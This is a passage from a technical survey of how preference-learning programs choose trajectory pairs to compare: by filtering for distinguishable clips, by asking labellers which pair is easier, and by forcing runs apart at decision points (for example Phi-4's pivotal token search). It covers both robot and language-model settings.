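| Opening a drawer | 73% | 47% | 84% | 79% | 99% |
| Hammering a nail | 15% | 5% | 27% | 29% | 72% |
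| Closing a box | 8% | 7% | 29% | 18% | 95% |
| Inserting a peg | 22% | 24% | 24% | 23% | 88% |

Of the six preference-based methods compared, CLARIFY did best on all nine tasks at the lower threshold and on eight at the higher one. A stricter teacher did not always make learning worse, but several tasks remained far from solved at either setting. The researchers had also raised the quality of some recordings, because otherwise every method might have failed with a teacher that skipped so much.

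The experiments left ties between visibly different clips out of the reward model's training data, even though such ties are evidence about the reward. LiRE, a competing method, normally learns from ties but could not do so in these experiments.

### Visible movement in different directions

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, choose pairs for robot arms from the movement of the robot's hand, without consulting the reward model. The first score is

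m = 1/Σf(p),

where the sum runs over the hand positions in both segments and f(p) measures how crowded the positions near p are within the same segment. To calculate f, the program places a small bell curve on every recorded position and averages the curves. For movement along a line, a hand that spreads its time evenly over ten times the curve's width has about a quarter of the density of one that stays still. A high m therefore means that both segments show plenty of motion.

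The program draws random pairs from the agent's record and keeps the 30% with the highest m. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main axis along which the hand moved in each segment, and requests preferences for the pairs whose axes have the lowest cosine similarity. Two identical segments have a similarity of 1, so they rank last.

An axis does not record the direction of travel, because the analysis ignores the order of the positions. Pulling a drawer open and pushing it shut along the same line therefore give the same axis, although anyone could tell the two movements apart. The sign of an axis is also arbitrary, so under the published formula two nearly parallel movements could score close to −1 if the software returned one axis reversed. The score also ignores earlier answers, so it can keep selecting pairs whose winner the reward model can already predict.

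SENIOR adds an exploration bonus, which is highest at hand positions that are common in the preference data but rarely visited by the agent. Ni and colleagues tested the whole system on six simulated tasks, such as opening a window or locking a door, with 250 or 1,000 labels per run depending on the task. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding it to MRN, a method that also adjusts its reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the preference data, raised the rate from 54% to 97%. On a physical arm, the policies trained with SENIOR and MRN opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 55% for the best competing method.

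A simulated teacher supplied every label and always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. The results therefore cannot show that moving clips are easier for people to judge, because this teacher could label any pair correctly, however hard it would be for a person. The improvement must come from what the clips contain or from the exploration bonus, each of which improved on MRN when Ni and colleagues tested it without the other. Performance fell sharply when they made 10% of the labels wrong in two tasks, but without human labellers the study could not test whether SENIOR prevents labelling mistakes.

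### Asking which pair is easier

A program can also let the person help choose the pair. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the distinguishability query, which shows the person two pairs of trajectories. The person says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory from that pair only.

The first answer adds information about how strongly the person prefers one trajectory. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, a consistent person's ordinary answers could not show whether the win was worth more than the 10-point loss. A distinguishability query could use the win and the safe zero as the first pair, and the safe zero and the loss as the second. The first pair has the wider gap if the win is worth 11, and the second does if it is worth 9, so the answer shows whether the gamble is worth taking. If people choose between the pairs according to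 the logistic formula, they would pick the first pair 73% of the time when the win is worth 11 and 27% of the time when it is worth 9.

This works only if "easier to tell apart" means a larger difference in value. Two routes can look very different and be equally good. Someone might reasonably call that pair easy to distinguish, which would mislead a program that treats the answer as a strong preference. The query also contains four trajectories, as many as two ordinary queries, and produces two answers, so it saves viewing time only if the person can reject the harder pair quickly. Its clearest advantage is that if one pair shows the same trajectory twice, the person can answer about the other pair instead of guessing.

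*Comparing Comparisons* reports faster learning than earlier methods and questions that are easier for people to answer. The benefit was clearest in classic control problems, where the strength of a preference matters for choosing under risk. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, but uses a language model as the annotator. It sees two prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and decides which preference is stronger. In the example it is given, the prompt asks for a poem about dogs, the chosen answer is a poem about a dog, and the rejected answer is a poem about a cat.

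### Labels from people

The S-EPOA and CLARIFY teams collected some human labels, but the researchers did the labelling themselves, using 1.5-second clips. For S-EPOA, they judged 60 pairs at each of several differences in true reward, and their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They then gave 20 labels per run, with three runs each for S-EPOA and three rival methods, and found S-EPOA's pairs easier to distinguish.

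In the larger test, a two-legged robot was trained to walk. Each method had three runs of 100 queries, and the labellers could skip unclear pairs.

| Measure | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Return of the trained robot | 266 | 421 |

From 100 queries, OPRL therefore received roughly 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and CLARIFY 55 correct and 8 wrong. On the same task, the simulated teacher at ε = 0.5 answered only 16% of OPRL's pairs and 47% of CLARIFY's. People answered many of the pairs that the simulated teacher would have skipped, and often got them wrong, so a realistic simulated teacher would need to attempt such pairs and make mistakes on them too.

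These results favour CLARIFY, but the labellers knew the task well and followed instructions that ranked the components of the true reward by importance. People judging by their own preferences would have no such ranking. Neither study reports labelling times, so neither shows whether clearer pairs are also quicker to judge.

### What a labelling interface can add

Some pairs are hard because the person misses a visible difference. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (*FARPLS*, 2024) began by watching 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved cans from a table into bins. Some people overlooked details such as a slight collision, and some changed their criteria after seeing something new. One person thought it important that the robot never knock over a can, until a video showed the robot picking up a fallen can without trouble.

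The labelling system FARPLS measures 11 features of each trajectory, including collisions, speed and grip position, and uses them to group similar trajectories and order the pairs. It first shows people pairs from groups they have not seen, giving priority to trajectories that differ widely, so that they learn the range of behaviour early. It orders later pairs by an average of several rankings, which also account for how often people have labelled a pair and how much they disagreed about it.

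The screen has buttons that jump to key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can. A chart shows how each trajectory's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the dataset. After the first 15 pairs and every 10 pairs after that, FARPLS repeats a pair the person has already judged. It shows praise if the two answers match and suggests a rest if they don't.

In the main study, 42 people each labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Half used FARPLS and half used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar.

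| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers on repeats | 79% | 89% |
| Average labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in confidence and mental effort were not. People who used the plain interface were less consistent but not clearly less confident. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which labels to trust, and a skip button will not prevent errors that people do not suspect.

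A rough calculation suggests that the two interfaces collected information at about the same speed. It ignores ties and assumes that each person has a settled preference on every pair but gives the wrong answer at a constant rate. Consistency of 79% then implies errors in about 12% of answers, and 89% implies about 6%. Halving the errors raises the information in each answer by about 44%, but FARPLS took 39% longer. The better labels would still be worth having if the program had few trajectories to show or could not recover from errors.

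The study changed the order, the display and the messages together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The order may also have affected the consistency score, because FARPLS drew its early repeats from pairs it had chosen to be distinct. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a person can miss the same collision twice, and Lyu and colleagues had no true preferences to compare the answers with.

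### Easy pairs and fine distinctions

Avoiding hard pairs can hide small preferences. Suppose the delivery robot's customer prefers the front door to the back by 0.2 points, and a filter rejects pairs whose scores differ by less than one point. The program will never compare two trips that differ only in the door. It could compare trips that also differ by 200 metres of quiet street, which is worth two points. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, the customer would pick the quieter trip 90% of the time if it ended at the front door and the other at the back, and 86% of the time if the doors were swapped. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take nearly 1,000 answers, while comparing the doors directly would take about 400.

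The filter does more damage if the customer never makes mistakes on easy pairs, because the quieter trip would then win every time and the answers would contain no information about the customer's preference about the door. Direct comparison also misses this small preference if the customer cannot feel a difference of 0.2 points and guesses.

However, many fine distinctions can be learned from pairs that differ more widely. If each metre of quiet street is worth the same, comparing trips that differ by 200 metres also shows how the robot should choose between trips that differ by 20. This fails for a customer who values only the first 200 metres, or for a feature like the choice of door, where the difference cannot be made larger.

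CLARIFY provides the most direct experimental evidence that choosing only easy pairs can reduce performance. Mu and colleagues replaced its sampling step with a rule that always took the pairs most likely to get a clear answer. With the simulated teacher at ε = 0.5, success fell from 78% to 61% at turning a dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. DAPPER also learned more slowly when it favoured rankable pairs too strongly. But the S-EPOA, CLARIFY and SENIOR experiments measured only how well the agent did the task, not whether the learned reward ranked close trajectories correctly. Task success doesn't establish this, because a robot can open a drawer without knowing which of two good ways a person prefers.

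A study could also start with easy pairs to establish the main preferences and show closer ones later. FARPLS orders its pairs roughly this way. For language models, *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how easy a labelled pair is by the gap between the two answers' scores from an automatic judge, and argues that small gaps make the training updates unstable. Those pairs are already labelled, so their order can help only the training. When people label pairs in this order, it might also improve their labels on the hard pairs, because they would have settled their criteria by then. Average labelling time in the FARPLS group fell as people gained experience and rose slightly near the end, possibly because the last pairs were harder. The study did not measure whether the early practice made the last labels more accurate.

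## Forcing two runs apart at a decision, 2024 to 2026

A program that can return an agent to an earlier state can get a different second trajectory directly, by a method called forced divergence. Suppose the delivery robot has finished a trip along the high street. A simulator can put it back at the junction where it chose that street, forbid that street, and let it complete the trip again. The two trajectories are identical up to the junction, called the fork point, and separate there.

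In full, the program

1. records a run, saving the state and the policy's action probabilities at each step,
2. goes through the record from the start until it reaches a nontrivial decision, where at least two available actions lead to meaningfully different continuations,
3. restores the state saved there,
4. sets the probability of the original action to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and samples a replacement,
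5. lets the policy continue as usual to the end.

When a language model's trajectory is only text, restoring the state means keeping the text up to the fork and generating the rest again. For an agent that edits files or fills a shopping basket, restoring the state also means resetting the environment, either from a snapshot or by repeating the agent's earlier actions.

In 2012, Wilson and colleagues compared two runs that started from the same state but came from different policies. Research on explaining agents to people also used forks early on. Work on disagreement states (2021) looks for states in which two agents would act differently and shows how each would continue. Deviate and Continue (2024) makes a copy of a trajectory depart from the original so that people can compare how a learned reward scores the two. Both methods help people understand what an agent or reward model has already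 learned, whereas a preference query collects new information.

### Choices that are not decisions

The second step is the difficult one because many apparent choices aren't real. Sometimes only one action is legal, as in a one-way tunnel, and the program can skip such states by checking the list of legal actions. Sometimes two actions only change the order of events. A coding agent ends up with the same information whether it reads file A or file B first. A language model also constantly chooses between synonyms, line breaks and brackets. If the program forbids a closing bracket, the only notable difference in the second run may be a syntax error.

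Picking points where the model is uncertain does not remove these false choices. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) restarted a small language model at points selected partly for its uncertainty. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the chance of a new first token was about 69%, but only 48% of the new branches took a different sequence of actions. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the figures were 63% and 74%, so some branches must have repeated the first token and separated later.

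Researchers have used several filters to avoid trivial forks. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) allows forks only at line breaks, because a fork in the middle of a word tends to produce trivial differences. In *SWE-Trail*, a system for collecting coding agents' training runs, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample several next actions and group the equivalent ones before running any. A program could also run both actions for a few steps and reject the fork if they reach the same state and nothing the learner uses differs along the way. This would catch reordered steps with much less computation than a complete run.

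### One draw instead of nine

For the robot's 90/10 choice between the high street and the canal, redrawing the second trip until it differs from the first takes about nine draws on average, while forcing takes one. For 100 pairs, redrawing takes about 911 second trips and forcing takes 100. Each forced trip also starts at the junction instead of the depot. With a 99/1 split, redrawing would take about 99 draws per pair.

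With a single decision, the two methods produce the same mix of pairs. Each pair contains one canal trip, even though the robot seldom uses the canal. This is useful if the robot is neglecting a good route, but less so if the action is rare because it is bad. Suppose the robot takes the high street 90% of the time, the canal 9% of the time, and drives into the water 1% of the time. About one forced pair in ten would then include a trip into the water, and the customer's answer to those pairs would be predictable. A program can avoid many such pairs by estimating their information gain before showing them.

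The methods differ when a trip involves several decisions. Suppose the robot chooses a route, then a side of the street, then an entrance, each with an independent 90/10 split. The table shows how many of 300 pairs would differ in only one decision. "Rotate the fork" means using each decision as the fork point in 100 pairs.

| Method | Only the route | Only the side | Only the entrance | Second runs |
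|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw until the trips differ | 86 | 86 | 86 | About 895 |
| Always fork at the route | 202 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Rotate the fork | 67 | 82 | 100 | 300, mostly shorter |

If the program always forks at the first decision, every pair shows two different routes. The later choices also differ in about a third of the pairs, but because the route always differs too, the customer's preference between entrances is mixed up with a preference between routes, which may be much stronger. Rotating the fork among the decisions fixes this, because pairs that fork at the entrance differ only there. The two trips share everything before the entrance, and no decisions follow it.

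Redrawing also isolates all three decisions, so the main advantage of rotating is that it needs fewer runs. The program could isolate the route more often by repeating the first trip's choices after the fork wherever they are still possible. Without this, the two trips use the same entrance only 82% of the time.

### Fork placement in reinforcement learning

Most experiments on where to fork a trajectory come from reinforcement learning, where an agent usually learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Comparing two continuations from the same state helps to show whether the action at the fork mattered. No one states a preference between the continuations, but the results are still relevant to preference learning, because a fork whose continuations all end the same way is of little use in either setting.

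He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, start with one complete run and fork it at the steps where the policy's next choice has the highest entropy. At each fork they restore the environment, sample other actions and run them to the end. If K continuations from a fork earn returns G₁ to G_K, the estimated advantage of the first action is

G₁ − (G₂ + … + G_K)/(K − 1).

The shared beginning makes this estimate less noisy. The variance of the return equals its average variance after the fork plus the variance caused by reaching different states before it. Comparing continuations from one state removes the second part. He et al. measured about half as much variance in their training updates as they did with independent runs.

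Their program's estimate depends on sampling the other actions from the ordinary policy instead of forbidding the original one. Suppose a high-street trip is worth 1 point and a canal trip 3. The 90/10 policy earns 1.2 on average, so the high street is 0.2 below average. If the program forbade the high street, it would always compare it with the canal and get a shortfall of 2, which is ten times too large. Multiplying that result by the total probability of the other actions, here 0.1, corrects it. A preference query needs no such correction, because the customer compares the two trips with each other, not with the policy's average.

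To test the placement rule, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop with four forks per run. The highest-entropy forks led to a success rate of 67.8%, compared with 65.2% for equally spaced forks and 64.5% for random ones. The lowest-entropy forks produced nearly identical continuations, so they led to a rate of 60.8%, below the 62.4% for independent runs on a similar budget. Using a separate network to find forks where the predicted value varied most gave 68.4%. Each figure averages three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points.

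Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, which may have little to do with their consequences. If the delivery robot chose its side of the street 50/50 and its route 90/10, the highest-entropy rule would fork at the choice of side (1 bit, against 0.47 for the route), even if the customer cared only about the route.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* therefore looks for the step that most changes the answer a model expects to give. At up to 16 line breaks in a worked solution, the program adds the words "So the final answer is" and records the model's probabilities for the next token. Let p and q be these probabilities at two neighbouring line breaks and m their average. The change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

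JS = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2,

where H is entropy. If the model moves from 90% confidence in one of two answers to 90% confidence in the other, JS is 0.53 bits. This equals the information gain from the earlier 0.9/0.1 question about quiet streets. The program forks just before the step with the largest change, so the new run replaces that step. In one long solution to a competition problem, six of the ten forks chosen by entropy fell where success was already certain.

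Chen and colleagues combine entropy with disagreement between two models. They use distillation, in which a larger teacher model scores every token that a smaller student model generates, so their method needs no reward for success. The method ranks positions in the student's run by the student's entropy and by how much less probability the teacher assigns to the token than the student does. It then averages the two ranks and samples two new continuations from each of three high-ranking positions.

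The table compares placement rules within each study. "Simple rule" means forking at random in the studies by He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, and at the midpoint in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*. The figures are percentages of tasks solved or questions answered correctly.

| Test | Simple rule | Entropy | Change in expected answer | Entropy plus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
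| He and colleagues, WebShop | 64.5 | 67.8 | – | – |
| *Fork Where…*, OLMo 7B, maths | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | – |
| *Fork Where…*, OLMo 7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | – |
| *Fork Where…*, Nemotron 9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | – |
| *Fork Where…*, Qwen 4B, maths | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 50.7 | 55.7 | – | 57.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, maths | 40.1 | 43.2 | – | 44.4 |

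Placement clearly matters in some of these tests, but no rule is best everywhere. Entropy worked well when He and colleagues measured it only at the boundaries between an agent's actions, where uncertainty is more likely to concern what to do. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* measured a version of it across stretches of written reasoning, where it did worse than the midpoint in four of six comparisons, including two that the table omits. On ALFWorld, adding disagreement to entropy led to three more tasks solved out of 140. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* also reports each method's results from the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems, which inflates all the results.

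A good rule for choosing where to fork has limited effect once a policy has become very consistent. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, continuations from a trained Qwen model reached the same final answer 63% of the time, compared with about 5% before training. The choice of fork still made a difference, with continuations disagreeing 55% of the time at forks in the top third for change in expected answer and 24% in the bottom third.

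### Pivotal token search

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Phi-4 partly on preference pairs that differ at one token. *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives two reasons for not using only complete answers. A correct answer can include a bad choice that the model happened to recover from, and DPO would make that choice more likely along with the rest. Many tokens in the answer also do not affect its success and only add noise.

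Their method, pivotal token search, looks for tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct answer. It needs questions that a program can check, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a result with the known one. The search

1. takes a question that the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, along with one complete answer,
2. estimates the chance of success at the start and end of that answer, by sampling many completions from each point and checking them,
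3. discards the stretch between the two points if the chance has changed by less than a threshold,
4. otherwise splits the stretch in two, estimates the chance at the split, and repeats the test on each part,
5. marks a token as pivotal when a stretch has shrunk to that token and the change is still large,
6. stores the text before the pivotal token as the prompt, with one next token that raises the chance of success as the preferred answer and one that lowers it as the rejected answer.

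Suppose an answer has eight tokens, and the third raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. If the search splits each stretch in the middle, it discards tokens five to eight, then tokens one and two, and then finds the third. It estimates the chance at five points instead of nine. In a long answer it avoids many more estimates, because it can discard hundreds of tokens at once.

The search can also miss pivotal tokens. If the second token raises the chance of success by 0.4 and the third lowers it by 0.4, the first half shows no net change and the search discards both tokens. Abdin and colleagues note that it finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction through the answer.

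The estimates also need many samples. An illustration with GPT-4o used 529 completions at each token. Near a 50% chance of success, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.03. With 16 completions it would be 0.18, and a threshold of 0.2 would select many tokens that don't affect the chance of success.

Phi-4 had two rounds of DPO. The first used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all of them from the search, and the second used about 850,000 pairs of complete answers judged by GPT-4o. The table gives some benchmark scores.

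| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs only | Judged answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH, competition problems | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Pivotal pairs helped more with reasoning, while answer pairs labeled by a GPT-4 judge helped more on ArenaHard, which also uses a GPT-4 judge. The two rounds used different questions and different sources of labels, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from where the pairs forked. Measuring that would require comparing pivotal pairs with pairs from the same questions that fork at random tokens.

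A pivotal token need not be a mistake. In one example, the preferred token leads the model to cross-multiply an equation, and the rejected one leads it to multiply both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. A mathematician comparing the two tokens would have no reason to prefer either. Pivotal token search therefore finds comparisons that suit a program that checks answers but may not suit a human judge.

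### Why a shared beginning drops out of training

When two trajectories separate at a fork, DPO learns only from what follows it. Let c be the shared beginning, and let a and b be the two continuations. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its beginning multiplied by that of its continuation, so

log π(c, a) = log π(c) + log π(a | c).

DPO subtracts the corresponding expression for b, along with the same terms for the reference model. The two copies of log π(c) cancel, which leaves

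β·[log(π(a | c)/π_ref(a | c)) − log(π(b | c)/π_ref(b | c))].

The shared beginning still affects the result, because the model uses it to predict each continuation, but training neither raises nor lowers the probability of the beginning itself. When the two runs are independent, every token contributes to the update, including hundreds unrelated to why one run was better.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents*. They look for sentences in which a coding agent commits to a decision, such as how to read an unclear requirement. Their program cuts the record just before the sentence and samples up to 16 continuations. The model itself then judges how each continuation justifies its decision. Reasoning from the specification or from evidence in the code counts as better than guessing what the hidden tests expect. Decisions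 justified in the preferred way were right about 70% of the time, compared with 36% for those based on likelihood or risk.

The program pairs one continuation of each kind from the same fork and drops any fork that produced only one kind. With GLM-5.3, 1,668 forks gave 2,843 pairs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the preferred behaviour was to run a test before moving on, 2,203 forks gave 6,391 pairs. The DeepSeek labels came from the agent's tool call, so no judge had to interpret its reasoning. The researchers held out whole tasks for testing because a random split would have put near-duplicate forks in both the training and test data.

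The objective averages the log-ratios over a window of tokens instead of summing them, so any shared tokens inside the window would cancel exactly only if the two windows had the same total weight. An optional term directly rewards the chosen continuation. This should limit likelihood displacement, which is a particular risk when the two answers are so similar.

Luo and colleagues used these pairs to train a draft model, a small model that speeds up a large one by proposing its next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. They trained the draft model to favour the worse kind of reasoning, so that the large model would reject its proposals and write the important sentences itself, with less numerical error. GLM-5.3 then solved 67.6% of a set of long coding tasks instead of 60.6%. With the same pairs reversed, it solved 55.7%. These results support the researchers' idea about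 numerical error, but they do not show that fork pairs are a better way to teach a model preferences.

In a separate test on unseen tasks, the draft models scored the chosen continuation higher in 85% of pairs about running tests and 64% of pairs about how the agent justified its decision. When pairs were labelled by whether the decision was right, typical accuracy was close to 50%. Even if a fork isolates the difference that matters, a small model may not be able to detect it.

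### Sibling runs with tools

In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs for an agent that uses software tools. The agent first completes a task in a simulated environment, such as updating a reminder from the contents of a note. The method then restores the environment at selected points in that run and asks the same model for alternative next turns. Each alternative continues to the end of the task, where a program checks whether the agent did what the user asked.

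If two different turns from the same point lead to different results, the one that leads to success becomes the preferred answer and the other the rejected one. DPO trains only on those two turns, and the later steps are used only to label them.

The researchers collected 1,150 pairs this way, after training the model on about 30,000 successful demonstrations. Training on the pairs raised its scores on three tests by 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points. On one of them, MCP-Atlas, the gain amounts to three more tasks solved out of 89. In one category of another test, performance fell by 1.5 points. The gains are encouraging for so few pairs, but without a comparison with pairs of complete runs, it's unclear whether the shared beginning caused them.

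The method also works only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from the same state. If every alternative succeeds, the program cannot form a pair, even if a user would strongly prefer one of them, for instance because it asked before deleting a file.

### Where coding runs separate

Independent runs of a coding agent often repeat one another. If seven of eight runs take the same sequence of actions, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two matching runs. The other seven pairs all make the same comparison, so the eight runs produce only one distinct query.

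Li and colleagues measured this kind of redundancy in five independent attempts at each of 300 programming problems. One attempt per problem solved 58.4 on average. A second attempt added 13.1, and a fifth added only 3.4. Failed attempts tended to edit the same files. The researchers could calculate the overlap for 198 of the problems that the agent never solved. In 93 of these, every pair of attempts changed exactly the same files.

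They then looked for natural forks in the problems that the agent had solved in some attempts but not others. For each problem, a language model compared the most similar successful and failed attempts to find their first meaningful difference. It also judged whether the two situations were close enough to compare and whether both actions were reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol found a suitable fork in 26 of 43 problems and GLM-5.1 in 31, with 20 problems in common.

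Two models that picked 26 and 31 problems at random would agree on about 19, so that overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. The audit suggests that such forks are common, but a program that relies on a language model to find them will get different results from different models.

SWE-Trail uses earlier attempts to decide where a new one should fork. For instance, if all the failed attempts kept reading files after an edit without running tests, the program watches for that situation. When it occurs, the coding agent proposes several next actions without seeing the earlier attempts. The program runs the agent's default action and one alternative for a few steps from the same state, then continues with whichever made better progress, or with the default if the evidence is unclear.

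The training data contains only the selected route, so the student model learns by imitation, not from preference pairs. Students trained on these runs scored 2.33 percentage points higher on one test and 1.60 points higher on another than students trained on independent runs. On the first test, the gain was only 0.11 points when the same process was run without the earlier attempts. The difference suggests that information about where earlier runs went wrong helps a program decide where to fork, although it could also come from the evidence the program used to choose between the two routes.

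### Luck after the fork

Two trajectories can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the action chosen at the fork. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the program runs each once, the results differ 52% of the time, and the better action produces the successful run in only 69% of those comparisons. If both actions succeed half the time, the results still differ in half the pairs, and the labels for those pairs favor one action or the other at random.

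Running each action 16 times and comparing the totals would raise the share of correct labels to about 90%, excluding ties, but would take 32 runs per pair. Pivotal token search also requires many runs. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model choose its most likely token at every step after the fork. This removes the randomness of the model's own choices with little extra computation, but it tests each action with only one continuation, which may not be typical.

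Luck matters less when people compare whole trajectories and a reward model scores each one as a whole. If a parcel arrives late because a pipe burst on the canal path, the customer may prefer the other trip, and that label is correct for those two trips. It becomes wrong when it is used to judge the choice of route, as happens when DPO trains only on the action at the fork. Where a simulator allows it, exposing both runs to the same chance events after the fork would help.

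### Returning to the fork, and asking people

Forcing two runs apart requires an environment that the program can restore to a saved state. He et al. assume that a restored state behaves exactly as the original did, and restoring was fast in their test environments. A snapshot took 0.04 seconds on WebShop, where a run lasted 11 seconds, and 1.9 seconds on a set of real programming problems, where a run lasted about three minutes.

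Many agents cannot return to the exact state in which they made a decision. A program cannot take back an email or restore a live website to its earlier state. A physical delivery robot could drive back to the junction, but the traffic would have changed and the battery would be lower. The robot could instead predict the second trip with a learned dynamics model, like Liu and colleagues' planner.

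The labels in the three preference-pair studies came from automated sources rather than people: answer checkers for Phi-4's pivotal pairs, a model or a record of tool calls for Luo and colleagues, and task-checking programs for Yuan and colleagues. An automatic check can be run thousands of times, and pivotal token search relies on this to find forks. Human preferences are most useful where no such check exists, so the program would need another way to choose where to fork. It could generate a few continuations at several decisions and ask a person to compare the pair with the highest information gain, since a reward model can score the continuations without running each one many times.

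The shared beginning could also save the customer time. If two 30-minute trips separate after 20 minutes, the customer can watch the beginning once and then both endings, which takes 40 minutes instead of 60. Starting both videos at the fork would take only 20 minutes, but the customer might then miss something that affects the judgement, such as a parcel that was already damaged. As with trips from a single depot, nobody could tell from the answers whether the shared part was any good. Testing that would require forks at earlier decisions.
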